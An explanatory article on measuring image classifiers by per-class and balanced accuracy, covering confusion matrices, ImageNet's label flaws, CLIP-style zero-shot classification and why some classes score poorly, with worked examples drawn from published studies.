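# Per-class accuracy and chance-level baselines in the evaluation of image classifiers

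## What top-1 accuracy counts and how it can be split

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture by choosing from a list of possible answers, called classes. Researchers test it on images that people have already labelled. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice matches the label.

Top-1 accuracy is an average over images, so it depends on both how well the classifier recognises each kind of image and how many images of each kind the test set contains. To separate these effects, evaluators also report accuracy for parts of the test set, a practice known as disaggregation.

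### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to sort 200 photographs into dogs, cats and foxes. The test set is unbalanced, with 120 dogs, 60 cats and 20 foxes. A confusion matrix counts how often each true class received each answer. Here, the rows are the true classes and the columns are the classifier's answers.

| True class | Answer "dog" | Answer "cat" | Answer "fox" | Images | Per-class accuracy |
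|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 108 | 9 | 3 | 120 | 90.0% |
| Cat | 12 | 45 | 3 | 60 | 75.0% |
| Fox | 9 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 40.0% |
| All | 129 | 57 | 14 | 200 | |
| Precision | 83.7% | 78.9% | 57.1% | | |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Top-1 accuracy is their sum over the total: (108 + 45 + 8) / 200, or 80.5%.

Per-class accuracy uses only one row of the confusion matrix. The classifier found 8 of the 20 foxes, so its accuracy on foxes is 40%. Statisticians call this the recall of the class, and medical researchers call it sensitivity. It is easy to confuse with the accuracy of sorting all 200 images into "fox" and "no fox". That accuracy is 91% here, but it provides almost no information about how well the classifier recognizes foxes, because most of it comes from the 174 of 180 dogs and cats that the classifier correctly did not label as foxes.

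Precision is calculated down a column. The classifier answered "fox" 14 times and was right 8 times, which gives 57.1%. This measures how far a user can trust the answer "fox", whereas recall measures how many of the foxes the classifier found. Because the two differ only in direction, a reader needs to know whether a published matrix has the true classes in its rows or its columns. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (Grandini, Bagli and Visani, 2020) puts them in the rows, as above, while *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts them in the columns.

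Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the per-class accuracies, which here is (90 + 75 + 40) / 3 = 68.3%, twelve points below top-1 accuracy on the same 200 answers. Opitz calls it "macro recall". *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, defines it as the mean of the sensitivities. Tables of image benchmarks often list it as "mean per-class recall" or "mean per class".

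The two averages differ only in their weights. The prevalence of a class is its share of the test images: 0.60 for dogs, 0.30 for cats and 0.10 for foxes. Top-1 accuracy is the sum, over all classes, of prevalence times per-class accuracy:

top-1 accuracy = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.805

This identity holds for any classifier and any test set. Each class contributes its correct answers divided by all images, which equals (images of the class / all images) × (correct answers in the class / images of the class). *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018) shows the same steps for two classes. Balanced accuracy replaces the prevalences with equal weights, here one third each, so the weight on foxes rises from a tenth to a third.

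Opitz interprets balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy on images reweighted so that all classes have the same total weight. Each dog then counts as 0.56 of an image, each cat as 1.11 and each fox as 3.33, and the accuracy is (60 + 50 + 26.7) / 200, which is 68.3% again. Balanced accuracy is also the chance of a correct answer when someone draws a class at random and then draws an image from that class.

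Balanced accuracy is sometimes closer to top-1 accuracy, and it is higher when the rare classes are the easy ones. Grandini and colleagues give a four-class example with 1,550 items in which the classifier gets 5 of 62 items right in one small class and 87 of 95 in another. These two classes partly offset each other in balanced accuracy, which is 0.615, compared with a top-1 accuracy of 0.689.

The choice between top-1 and balanced accuracy depends on where the class sizes came from. If the test set has the same mix of dogs, cats and foxes that users will photograph, top-1 accuracy estimates how often those users will get a right answer. If the mix is an accident of how the images were collected, balanced accuracy is safer, because it doesn't change with the class sizes as long as the error rate on each class stays the same. Precision does change with the class sizes. Weighting the three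 classes equally in the example raises the precision of "fox" from 57.1% to 84.2%, even though the classifier's predictions are the same. Opitz found that papers often justify a "macro" metric with little more than a remark that the classes are imbalanced, which doesn't explain what the metric is meant to measure.

### Splitting by class and splitting by group

A class is what the classifier has to predict, while a group is a set of test images that share some other attribute, such as the perceived gender or skin tone of the person shown, the country where the photograph was taken, or the lighting. A group can also combine attributes, for instance women with darker skin. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "disaggregated evaluation" for assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. It gives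 the example of 100 data points, 90 from group A and 10 from group B, on which a system that is right on all of A and wrong on all of B has an accuracy of 90%. According to the paper, evaluators of face recognition have used groups since the early 2000s, some based on race, gender and age and others on pose and lighting.

The same attribute can be a class in one test and a group in another. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled with two gender categories and seven race categories. In one table, the model predicts gender, so the rows are gender classes and the columns are race groups. In another test on the same photographs, the model predicts race, so race is the class.

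Splitting only one way can mislead. Suppose that 145 of the animal photographs date from the daytime and 55 from the night:

| True class | Day | Night | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90 of 100 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| Cat | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Fox | 2 of 5 (40%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 122 of 145 (84.1%) | 39 of 55 (70.9%) | 161 of 200 (80.5%) |

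Within each class, the classifier is as accurate at night as during the day. Its overall accuracy, shown in the bottom row, is 13 points lower at night because foxes, the hardest class, make up 27% of the night images and 3% of the day images.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use the term label shift for cases where the prevalence of classes differs between groups but images of a given class have the same distribution in every group. They show that under label shift, any model that does not receive the group as an input performs equally well on a given class in every group. Its overall accuracy can still differ between groups.

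Splitting by class alone can lead to the reverse mistake, missing a real difference between day and night. If only the dogs in the table change, to 98 correct out of 100 by day and 10 out of 20 by night, accuracy on dogs is still 108 out of 120, but the classifier now misses half the dogs at night. This time the cause is the images themselves. Pfohl and colleagues call the pure form of this presentation shift, in which the prevalences match but the images of a class differ between groups. Distinguishing these cases requires splitting the table by both class and time of day.

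Some authors, including Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, reserve the word "group" for a single cell of such a table. In one of their tests, the model decides whether a person has blonde hair, using portraits from the celebrity dataset CelebA. Hair colour is the class and gender is the attribute, so there are four cells, one of which is blonde men. Another test combines two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of accompanying object, which makes eight cells. Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells and leaves fewer images in each.

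### ImageNet

The most common test set in this literature is the part of ImageNet used for an annual competition from 2010 onwards. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, and the organisers collected the photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Since 2012 the training set has held 1,281,167 images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. The validation set, on which most papers now report their scores, has 50,000 images, exactly 50 per class. There are a further 100,000 test images, 100 per class, whose labels the organisers did not release.

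The validation set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so a classifier's top-1 accuracy on it equals its balanced accuracy. Each class has 50 images, so each image accounts for two percentage points of its class's accuracy.

Other image benchmarks have classes of unequal size, and for some of them researchers conventionally report balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies. Of the 27 datasets that Radford and colleagues list, 20 use plain accuracy, four use the mean over classes (Caltech-101, Oxford-IIIT Pets, Oxford Flowers 102 and FGVC Aircraft), and three use other measures. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) gives class imbalance as a reason for such exceptions and adds that Caltech-101 has a catch-all "Background" class for images outside its proper categories. An average over such a suite therefore combines scores that weight classes differently.

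Each ImageNet picture has a single label, even when it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. The picture alone doesn't show which of the two the label refers to, so the competition's organisers allowed a classifier up to five predictions and counted the image as correct if one of them matched. From 2012 the competition used this measure, top-5 accuracy, exclusively. Papers have since gone back to the stricter top-1 accuracy. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, although they judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong and a third of the images to fit several labels.

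### Classifying with labels written as text

Training a conventional classifier fits one output to each class, so adding a class requires new labelled images and more training. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented in 2021, instead uses two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a piece of text. The team trained both networks together on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. Each training step used a large batch of image-text pairs, moving the vectors of each true pair closer together and those of all the mismatched pairs apart.

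To classify, the tester writes each label into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and has the text network turn each sentence into a vector. The image network does the same for the picture. The model then computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each text vector, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and smaller the further they diverge. The answer is the label with the highest similarity:

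answer = the class c for which cos(image vector, text vector of c) is largest

CLIP also converts the similarities into probabilities, but the conversion preserves their order, so it has no effect on top-1 accuracy.

In zero-shot classification, a model sorts images into classes specified only by text, without training on labelled examples of the task. It may well have been trained on thousands of captioned images of dogs, for example. The term also does not rule out tuning, since Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked scores on full validation sets while developing CLIP.

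The wording of the labels matters because the text network receives no other information about the classes. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine. In the Pets dataset "boxer" means a dog, but the word alone could also mean an athlete, so Radford and colleagues used the template "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." For ImageNet they wrote 80 templates, inserted every label into each one and averaged the resulting text vectors for each label. *Clipstral* (2026), which presents a recent model of the same type, still calls this procedure standard and uses the same 80 templates. The model's developers wrote six prompts of their own for a video dataset that had no agreed prompts, and turned raw labels such as "friedegg" into ordinary English. In the hair-colour test, Sarridis and colleagues had to specify what "not blonde" means, and chose a list that includes "black",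 "auburn" and "bald".

The tester chooses the label set (the list of answers the model may give) and can change it quickly without altering the model. Radford and colleagues describe this as the freedom to "roll your own classifier", but they also point out that the model can only pick from the labels it is given, even if none of them fits well.

The effect on the score can be large. Suppose that the classifier in the animal example is a CLIP-type model, and that the tester removes the 20 fox images and the "fox" label. The similarities for "dog" and "cat" don't change, so the 153 correct answers on dogs and cats remain correct. The six dogs and cats that the model had labeled as foxes now get whichever remaining label scores higher. Top-1 accuracy rises from 80.5% to between 85.0% and 88.3%, and the chance that a blind guess is correct rises from one in three to one in two. If the tester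 instead adds "wolf" and "coyote" to the original labels without adding any wolves or coyotes to the test set, accuracy can fall or stay the same but cannot rise.

The term "vision-language model" covers both CLIP-type models and models that take an image and a written question and answer in words. To test the second kind, the tester either lists the candidate classes in the question or lets the model answer freely and then matches the reply to a label. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) describes the trade-off between these methods. A free reply may be correct but fail to match the reference wording. Listing the classes removes most of that problem, but the choice of wrong options can raise or lower accuracy regardless of what the model can recognise. The arithmetic of the fox example also doesn't hold for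 these models. CLIP scores each label separately, whereas a model that answers in words processes the whole list at once, so removing "fox" or just reordering the options can change its choice between "dog" and "cat".

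## How a high average conceals weak classes

The ImageNet validation set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so each class has a weight of one thousandth in the top-1 accuracy. If a classifier went from recognising every image of a class to recognising none, its top-1 accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points.

If ten of 1,000 classes fall from 80% accuracy to zero, the average falls by 0.8 points. Differences between leading models can be smaller than that. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.56% for OpenCLIP and 85.09% for SigLIP 2, two of the strongest zero-shot models. SigLIP 2 would lose that lead if seven of its classes dropped from 80% to zero.

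The average does limit how many classes can be weak. At 85%, the errors amount to 15% of all images, which is enough to bring 150 classes to zero if the other 850 are perfect. More generally:

share of classes with accuracy t or lower ≤ (1 − average) / (1 − t)

This holds because each of those classes has an error rate of at least 1 − t, and together they can't contain more errors than the whole test set. An average of 85% therefore allows up to 300 classes at 50% or lower. The most accurate model that Volkov and colleagues tested, EVA-02, reached 90.05%, which still allows up to 99 classes at zero. But a classifier with every class at exactly 85% would also average 85%, so the per-class accuracies are needed to tell these cases apart.

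### Gains and losses that cancel

The difference in top-1 accuracy between two models is the average of 1,000 per-class differences, some positive and some negative. If one model is 30 points better on 100 classes, 30 points worse on another 100, and equal on the rest, the two have the same top-1 accuracy.

Volkov and colleagues found something similar within a single model, SigLIP 2. They used it to classify the ImageNet validation images in two ways. One was the usual zero-shot method, which relies on text labels. The other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which ignored the text labels and took the most common label among the most similar training images. For each class, they picked the best of eight text templates and the best number of neighbours. The averages were 89.96% with text and 88.65% with neighbours, but in many classes the two methods differed by 30 to 50 percentage points,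 with text better in some and neighbours better in others.

Using the better method for each class gave an average accuracy of 91.78%, compared with 88.65% for neighbours and 89.96% for text. Switching from neighbours to text therefore adds 3.13 points to the average through the classes that improve and takes away 1.82 points through the classes that get worse, but the average shows only the net gain of 1.31 points. All three averages are upper bounds, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the settings. Without those answers, they could build a combination that scored 86.90%, compared with 86.55% for neighbours alone.

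The average can also rise while the weakest classes get worse. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of wording the labels for CLIP. With the ViT-B/16 image network, replacing the single template "A photo of a {label}." with the usual ensemble of templates raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 66.75% to 68.22%. Average accuracy in the ten worst classes fell from 3.2% to 1.2%, or from 16 to 6 correct images out of 500, and in the fifty worst it fell from 13.3% to 12.0%. In the hundred worst it rose slightly. The worst classes were identified separately for each wording, so they may differ. With the larger ViT-L/14 network, the ensemble improved both the overall average and the average in the ten worst classes, so ensembles don't always have this effect.

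Shao and colleagues also built a method to help the weak classes. It finds classes whose images match a wrong label almost as well as the right one, uses the language model GPT-3 to write fuller descriptions of them, and favours templates that keep such classes apart. On ViT-B/16 it got 26 of the 500 images in the ten worst classes right, while the ordinary ensemble got 6. But its top-1 accuracy of 67.66% was lower than the ensemble's, so someone who looked only at top-1 accuracy would choose the ensemble.

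### Class accuracies measured on ImageNet

In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how much accuracy varies between classes on eight datasets with balanced classes. For ImageNet, they trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and a vision transformer, ViT-B, pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. They also ran two CLIP models zero-shot. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes and 100 test images per class, they trained two more convolutional networks.

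The comparison between models splits the classes into easy, medium and hard thirds, ranked by a reference model's accuracy on each class. The reference was ResNet-50 for the models trained on ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 for the CLIP models and WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-100. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Top-1 | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
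| *Trained and tested on ImageNet* | | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 77.8 | 93.1 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 100 | 16 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 94.1 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 100 | 16 |
| ViT-B | 83.6 | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 100 | 20 |
| *Zero-shot on ImageNet* | | | | | | |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.8 | 84.3 | 61.8 | 33.4 | 100 | 0 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.3 | 83.6 | 63.1 | 40.3 | 100 | 0 |
| *Trained and tested on CIFAR-100* | | | | | | |
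| ResNet-50 | 79.8 | 89.8 | 81.4 | 68.5 | 98 | 51 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 81.7 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 70.1 | 98 | 57 |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 did best on "ostrich", classifying all 50 images correctly, and worst on "screen", with 8 of 50 correct. To explain the gap, Cui and colleagues point to how varied the images of a class are and how much they overlap with other classes. A shortage of "screen" photographs doesn't explain it, because ImageNet has a similar number of training images for every class.

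ResNet-101 on ImageNet and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 have almost the same top-1 accuracy, 79.4% and 79.8%, but their accuracy on the worst class is 16% and 51%, respectively. This difference can't be inferred from the two averages. Some of it is expected, because the lowest of 1,000 class scores will usually be lower than the lowest of 100.

The choice of reference model affects the thirds. CLIP ResNet-50 defines them here, so its hard third will include some classes where it scored low only because of bad luck with the 50 images. CLIP ResNet-101 is scored on the same thirds. This probably explains part of why its accuracy is 7 points higher than ResNet-50's on the hard third and slightly lower on the easy third, even though it is the better model overall.

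Papers from 2025 and 2026 report similar differences, though mostly as summaries. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracy for the easy, middle and hard thirds of the classes, for several networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. A vision transformer with 80.4% top-1 accuracy overall had 94.5%, 83.9% and 62.7% in these thirds. A fine-tuned CLIP model (ViT-B/32) with 75.6% overall had 91.4%, 78.4% and 57.0%. The gap between the easy and hard thirds was still more than 30 points for both models, although the networks date from 2022 or earlier.

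In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, a study of models that answer in words, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images of 625 ImageNet classes. They separated the images on which the old and new labels agree from those on which they don't. On the original labels, EVA-02 led with 90.1%, while GPT-4o had 76.4% and InternVL3.5, an open model, had 64.3%. But on 1,894 images where annotators had replaced the original label with a single other one, InternVL3.5 came first of 13 models when scored against the new label, with 39.0%, and EVA-02 came twelfth with 26.8%.

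Low accuracy on a class can be partly due to the labels. When Cui and colleagues rescored ResNet-50 with annotations that allow several labels per image, its worst-class accuracy rose from 16% to 45%. Volkov and colleagues cite an estimate that only 32% of the "polecat" images are correctly labelled. SigLIP 2 reached 84% on that class when the label read "a origami polecat", but no more than 52% with any other template. ImageNet contains no origami polecats, so the 84% is a poor measure of how well the model recognizes polecats.

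### Ways to summarise 1,000 class accuracies

A list of 1,000 per-class accuracies is hard to read, so researchers have used several statistics to summarize it. The table applies some of them to four invented classifiers, each with 1,000 classes of equal size and a top-1 accuracy of 80%.

| Class accuracies | Worst class | Lowest tenth | Lowest third | Standard deviation (points) | Geometric mean |
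|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| B: 500 at 100%, 500 at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20 | 77.5% |
| C: 900 at 86.7%, 100 at 20% | 20% | 20% | 66.7% | 20 | 74.9% |
| D: 990 at 80.8%, 10 at 0% | 0% | 72.7% | 78.4% | 8 | 0% |

**Worst-class accuracy** is the easiest statistic to explain. On ImageNet, it depends on one class in a thousand and just 50 images, so chance and wrong labels affect it strongly. It also doesn't show whether the model does well on the next-worst class. In Cui and colleagues' results, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both score 16% and the two CLIP models both score zero, although the models in each pair differ on the hard third of classes. Once one class is at zero, the statistic can't fall any lower, however many other classes also reach zero.

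The **lowest tenth** is the average of the 100 lowest class accuracies. One can also average the lowest ten or fifty, as Shao and colleagues do. The lowest tenth is steadier than the accuracy of the worst class because on ImageNet it draws on 5,000 images. However, it can hide a small group of complete failures. In classifier D, ten classes have zero accuracy, but the lowest tenth is still 72.7%.

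Splitting the classes into thirds is coarser still. Accuracy on the lowest third is higher for classifier C than for B, even though C has 100 classes at 20% and B has none below 60%. Thirds do help show where an improvement came from. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the LDAM training method raised the top-1 accuracy of a fine-tuned CLIP model from 75.2% to 75.4%, while accuracy on the hard third fell by 0.3 points and rose on the other two. These changes are small and may be partly due to chance, but a reader who saw only the average would have no reason to check the hard third.

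The **standard deviation** measures how far class accuracies typically lie from their mean. It is the same for B and C because many moderately weak classes can produce the same value as a few very weak ones. It can also be low for a classifier that performs poorly on every class, so it is hard to interpret without the average.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a measure of this kind to compare 326 ImageNet models. Their "class balance" combines the standard deviation of the class accuracies with the standard deviation of the model's average confidence in each class:

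class balance = √[(1 − SD of accuracies) × (1 − SD of confidences)]

Models with higher accuracy strongly tended to have better class balance, but vision-language models were an exception. Compared with standard versions of the same networks, 24 vision-language models had lower accuracy (0.74 against 0.81) and much better balance (0.90 against 0.79). This is hard to reconcile with the CLIP results above, which include classes with zero accuracy. The balance formula may explain the discrepancy. A model scores 0.90 if its accuracy and confidence both have a standard deviation of 0.10 across classes, but also if its accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.19 and its confidence is the same in every class. A high balance score may therefore reflect even confidence more than even accuracy.

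The **geometric mean** multiplies the 1,000 accuracies and takes the thousandth root. Low values pull it down more than high values pull it up, which is why C scores below B. A single class at zero makes the result zero, so classifier D gets the same geometric mean as one that fails on every image. Shao and colleagues report this statistic averaged over 11 smaller datasets. For ViT-B/16, the template ensemble raised it from 15.1% to 33.5%, while average top-1 accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 65.7%. One would expect a jump that large if some datasets went from having a class at zero to having none. The harmonic mean, which they also report, has the same problem.

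The **sorted curve** keeps the most information. It plots all the class accuracies in order, usually from best to worst, and shows both a gradual decline and a sudden drop at the end. But it omits the class names. If the classes are sorted separately for each model, two models can have the same curve even when they fail on completely different classes. Cui and colleagues avoid this by plotting several models in the order of one reference model, so each class has the same position on the axis for every model.

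None of these numbers alone would separate all four invented classifiers well. The lowest tenth and the worst class together come close, and they take up only one line in a results table. Anyone who needs to know about a particular class needs the full list, which every evaluation of this kind already produces.

### The case for relying on the average

One can reasonably argue that weak classes matter less than their low accuracy suggests. If the remaining errors in a good model are mostly harmless, a class with 40% accuracy may have many minor errors, and a rising average is a sign of meaningful improvement.

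The best evidence for this comes from Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*. They wrote a program that sorts the errors of a classifier by severity and ran it on 962 models. It first clears answers that are really correct, either because two classes overlap in meaning or because the image shows several objects and the model named one that the original label leaves out. It then checks the remaining errors against four explanations, in this order:

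1. The model chose a very similar class, such as "cornet" for a French horn. The researchers grouped most of the classes into 161 families of lookalikes for this purpose.
2. The image shows something that isn't among the 1,000 classes, and the model chose the nearest class that is.
3. The object is an unusual example of its class.
4. The model named something that often appears together with the labelled object, such as "ski" for a picture of a ski mask in the mountains.

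The remaining errors count as severe failures. Peychev and colleagues found that the share of errors that are severe falls as top-1 accuracy rises. For artifacts (522 classes), the decline becomes about three times as steep above roughly 80% top-1 accuracy, while for organisms (410 classes) it is more even. The researchers conclude that top-1 accuracy understates progress but is still a valuable measure.

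The program's sorting of errors seems reasonably sound. Human experts had already explained 378 errors made by one large model. The program classified 62 of these as severe, which errs on the strict side, and its results matched the experts' on 73% of the rest.

This does answer part of the objection. It shows that raw class accuracies can make a model look worse than it is, and it fits the other evidence that large gains in the average usually reach the weak classes. From ResNet-50 to ViT-B in the results of Cui and colleagues, top-1 accuracy rose by 5.8 points and the hard third by 9.5. (The worst class rose by 4 points, which is two images.)

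A falling share of severe failures doesn't show that a classifier is reliable on any particular class, because the share is an average over hundreds of classes. Suppose one classifier makes 10,000 errors, of which 40% (4,000) are severe, and a better one makes 5,000, of which 20% (1,000) are severe. If the better one failed severely on every image in ten classes of 50 images each, those classes would account for 500 of its 1,000 severe failures, and the overall share would still be 20%. Peychev and colleagues found a much larger share of severe failures for artifacts than for organisms.

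Sorting errors by severity can also hide a weak class. If a model called every French horn a cornet, its accuracy on French horns would be zero, but the program would rate nearly all of those errors as the least severe kind. That rating is sensible for testing whether a model can roughly identify what an image shows. It is of little use to someone who needs to tell similar classes apart, such as an edible mushroom and a poisonous one that looks like it.

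Finally, the trend comes from models with a wide range of accuracies, but people often have to choose between models with similar accuracy. Peychev and colleagues found that models trained on more data tend to make fewer severe errors even at the same accuracy. The CLIP ensemble gained 1.5 points on average but lost accuracy in its fifty worst classes, so the trend would have been misleading there too. When two models differ by only a point or two, the average is weak evidence that the model with the higher average is also better on the classes a user cares about.

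## Why some classes score badly and how training choices move them

A class may score badly because the training set has too few images of it, it looks like another class, its images vary a great deal, or the test labels are wrong. The remedy depends on the cause, which the accuracy alone doesn't show. More training images can make up for a shortage, but they don't help when wrong test labels cause right answers to be counted as errors.

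### Four causes of a low score

A shortage of training images is the easiest cause to check, because it only requires counting them. It explains little on ImageNet, where *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found that only 104 of the 1,000 classes have fewer training images than the rest. It matters more in small datasets. Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Flowers102, which has between 40 and 258 photographs of each kind of flower. Accuracy on the worst class was 4.7% when the network was trained from scratch and 50% when it started from weights already trained on ImageNet. The flower photographs were the same both times, so much of the low accuracy without pretraining came from having too little training data.

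Classes can also score badly because they look alike. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that "cat" and "dog" had the lowest accuracies in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten classes of equal size. The network mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. The same classes tended to be weak across networks. The researchers compared how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average in different networks, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. Every pair of architectures scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. This suggests the data are the source of the weakness, but it doesn't show whether look-alike classes or bad labels are responsible, since all the networks used the same labels.

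Some classes cover a wide range of scenes. Cui and colleagues contrast "ostrich", "macaw" and "trilobite", which usually appear in simple pictures, with "velvet", which includes bags as well as clothes for people and pets. They found that the network's internal descriptions of images varied more within the hard classes. A class with varied scenes has fewer training images for each kind of scene, so they regard this variety as another form of imbalance.

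Finally, a class may score badly because its labels are wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) traces many labelling errors to the annotation procedure, in which annotators saw an image with one class name and decided whether that class was present. Someone looking at a school bus could reasonably accept "passenger car" without knowing that "school bus" was also on the list. Some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically duplicates. Others are nested. Peychev and colleagues point out that ImageNet defines "tusker" as an animal with tusks, which includes every African elephant. In the 625 classes that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, about 5% of the images had no correct label among the 1,000 classes. Their *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024) also reports duplicate images and mismatches between the training and test photographs.

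ResNet-50's worst class is "screen", largely because of how ImageNet is labeled. ImageNet also has a "monitor" class, and Kirichenko and colleagues list the two as practically indistinguishable. The corrected multi-label annotations in ReaL raised the network's worst-class accuracy to 45%, so "screen" must have reached at least that. But 45% is still far below the best class's 100%, so labels don't explain all of the differences.

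Look-alike classes and overlapping labels leave the same trace in a confusion matrix, where one other class takes most of the errors. To separate them, Kirichenko and colleagues calculate how often the corrected labels name both classes:

overlap of class k with class l = images with both labels / images with label k

The overlap is 87% for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", 64% for "sandbar" and "seashore", and 9% for "frying pan" and "wok". Answering "wok" for "frying pan" is therefore usually a real mistake, while answering "sunglasses" for "sunglass" usually isn't.

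A high score on a duplicate class is just as hard to interpret. Networks often tell duplicate classes apart better than chance, which Kirichenko and colleagues attribute to accidental differences in the images and in how people labelled them. Peychev and colleagues report that more accurate models rely on these differences more. Volkov and colleagues note that different projects to correct ImageNet's labels produced labels that are inconsistent with one another, because the projects kept the original list of classes.

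### Classifier or representation

The last layer of a conventional image network is a simple classifier. The layers before it turn the image into a list of numbers, called its features or its representation. The last layer holds one weight vector per class and multiplies it with the features:

score of class c = (length of weight vector c) × (length of features) × cos(angle between them)

The network may also add a constant for each class. A class could do badly because of its weight vector, or because the features of its images are mixed up with those of other classes. Cui and colleagues tested these explanations on ImageNet, which they compared with ImageNet-LT, a version in which a few classes have most of the images.

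A class with a longer weight vector tends to get higher scores. On ImageNet-LT, the common classes had longer vectors and higher accuracy. Retraining only the last layer, with all classes sampled equally, evened out the lengths and raised the accuracy of the rare classes. On ordinary ImageNet, the lengths were already about equal, but accuracy still varied widely between classes.

Cui and colleagues averaged the cosine between each class's weight vector and all the others, and found that most hard classes were further from the rest than easy classes were. This is surprising because a classifier can hardly separate two classes whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, so one would expect hard classes to lie close to others. Cui and colleagues suggest that training pushes the weight vectors of confused classes apart while the features of their images stay mixed.

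Two further tests removed the learned weight vectors. One used a nearest-neighbour classifier with 20 neighbours, and the other trained networks with weight vectors fixed in advance, all of equal length and with the same angle between every pair. (For 1,000 classes the cosine is −1/999, so the angle is just over 90 degrees.) Large differences in accuracy between classes remained in both tests. This is the best evidence that the representation is responsible, at least in networks trained this way. It applies less well to zero-shot models, whose weight vectors come from text. Switching SigLIP 2 from text labels to nearest neighbours changed its accuracy sharply on many classes, so the classifier mattered a great deal for those classes.

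Cui and colleagues define the prediction bias of a class as the total probability that the model gives it on images of other classes. This bias favoured common classes on ImageNet-LT and hard classes on ImageNet. On ImageNet it was strongest on images from other hard classes, so the model was mostly confusing hard classes with each other.

A short calculation links bias to accuracy. For each training image, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to a class's score is the probability given to that class, minus 1 if it is the right class. Once training has converged, these values sum to zero over the training set, so for every class:

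probability on its own images + probability on other images = number of its training images

If a class has 1,300 training images and the model assigns it a total probability of 260 on images of other classes, then 1,040 is left for its own images, an average of 80%. If the model assigns it 520 on other classes' images, the average falls to 60%. On ImageNet-LT, a common class can have a large bias and still do well because its total probability is so large. When classes are equal in size, more bias must mean less probability on the right images. Cui and colleagues argue that the wrong answers overwhelm the learning of the right ones, but the equation doesn't show which comes first, and overlapping features would produce both.

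The choice of remedy depends on why a class scores badly. When class sizes are uneven, adjusting the classifier can help the rare classes. On balanced ImageNet, giving hard classes more weight in training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the hard third by 2.0 points, but lowered it by 1.4 on the easy third and 1.3 on the medium third. Benz and colleagues found a worse trade-off on CIFAR-10. Multiplying the weight of "cat" by ten raised its accuracy from 83.7% to 84.1% but cut overall accuracy from 92.9% to 90.8%. With a weight of 100, accuracy on cats reached 97.0% and overall accuracy fell to 60.9%.

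Better features avoid this trade-off. When Cui and colleagues pretrained a vision transformer to fill in hidden parts of images, accuracy rose by 4.1 points on the hard third and by 1.1 on the easy third.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them, to give the network more variety to learn from. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, tested random cropping, which shows the network a random part of each picture, enlarged to full size. They lowered the smallest permitted part from 100% of the picture to the usual 8%, and averaged the results of 20 ResNet-50 networks at each step. Overall top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose as this minimum fell, but accuracy on "barn spider" dropped from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

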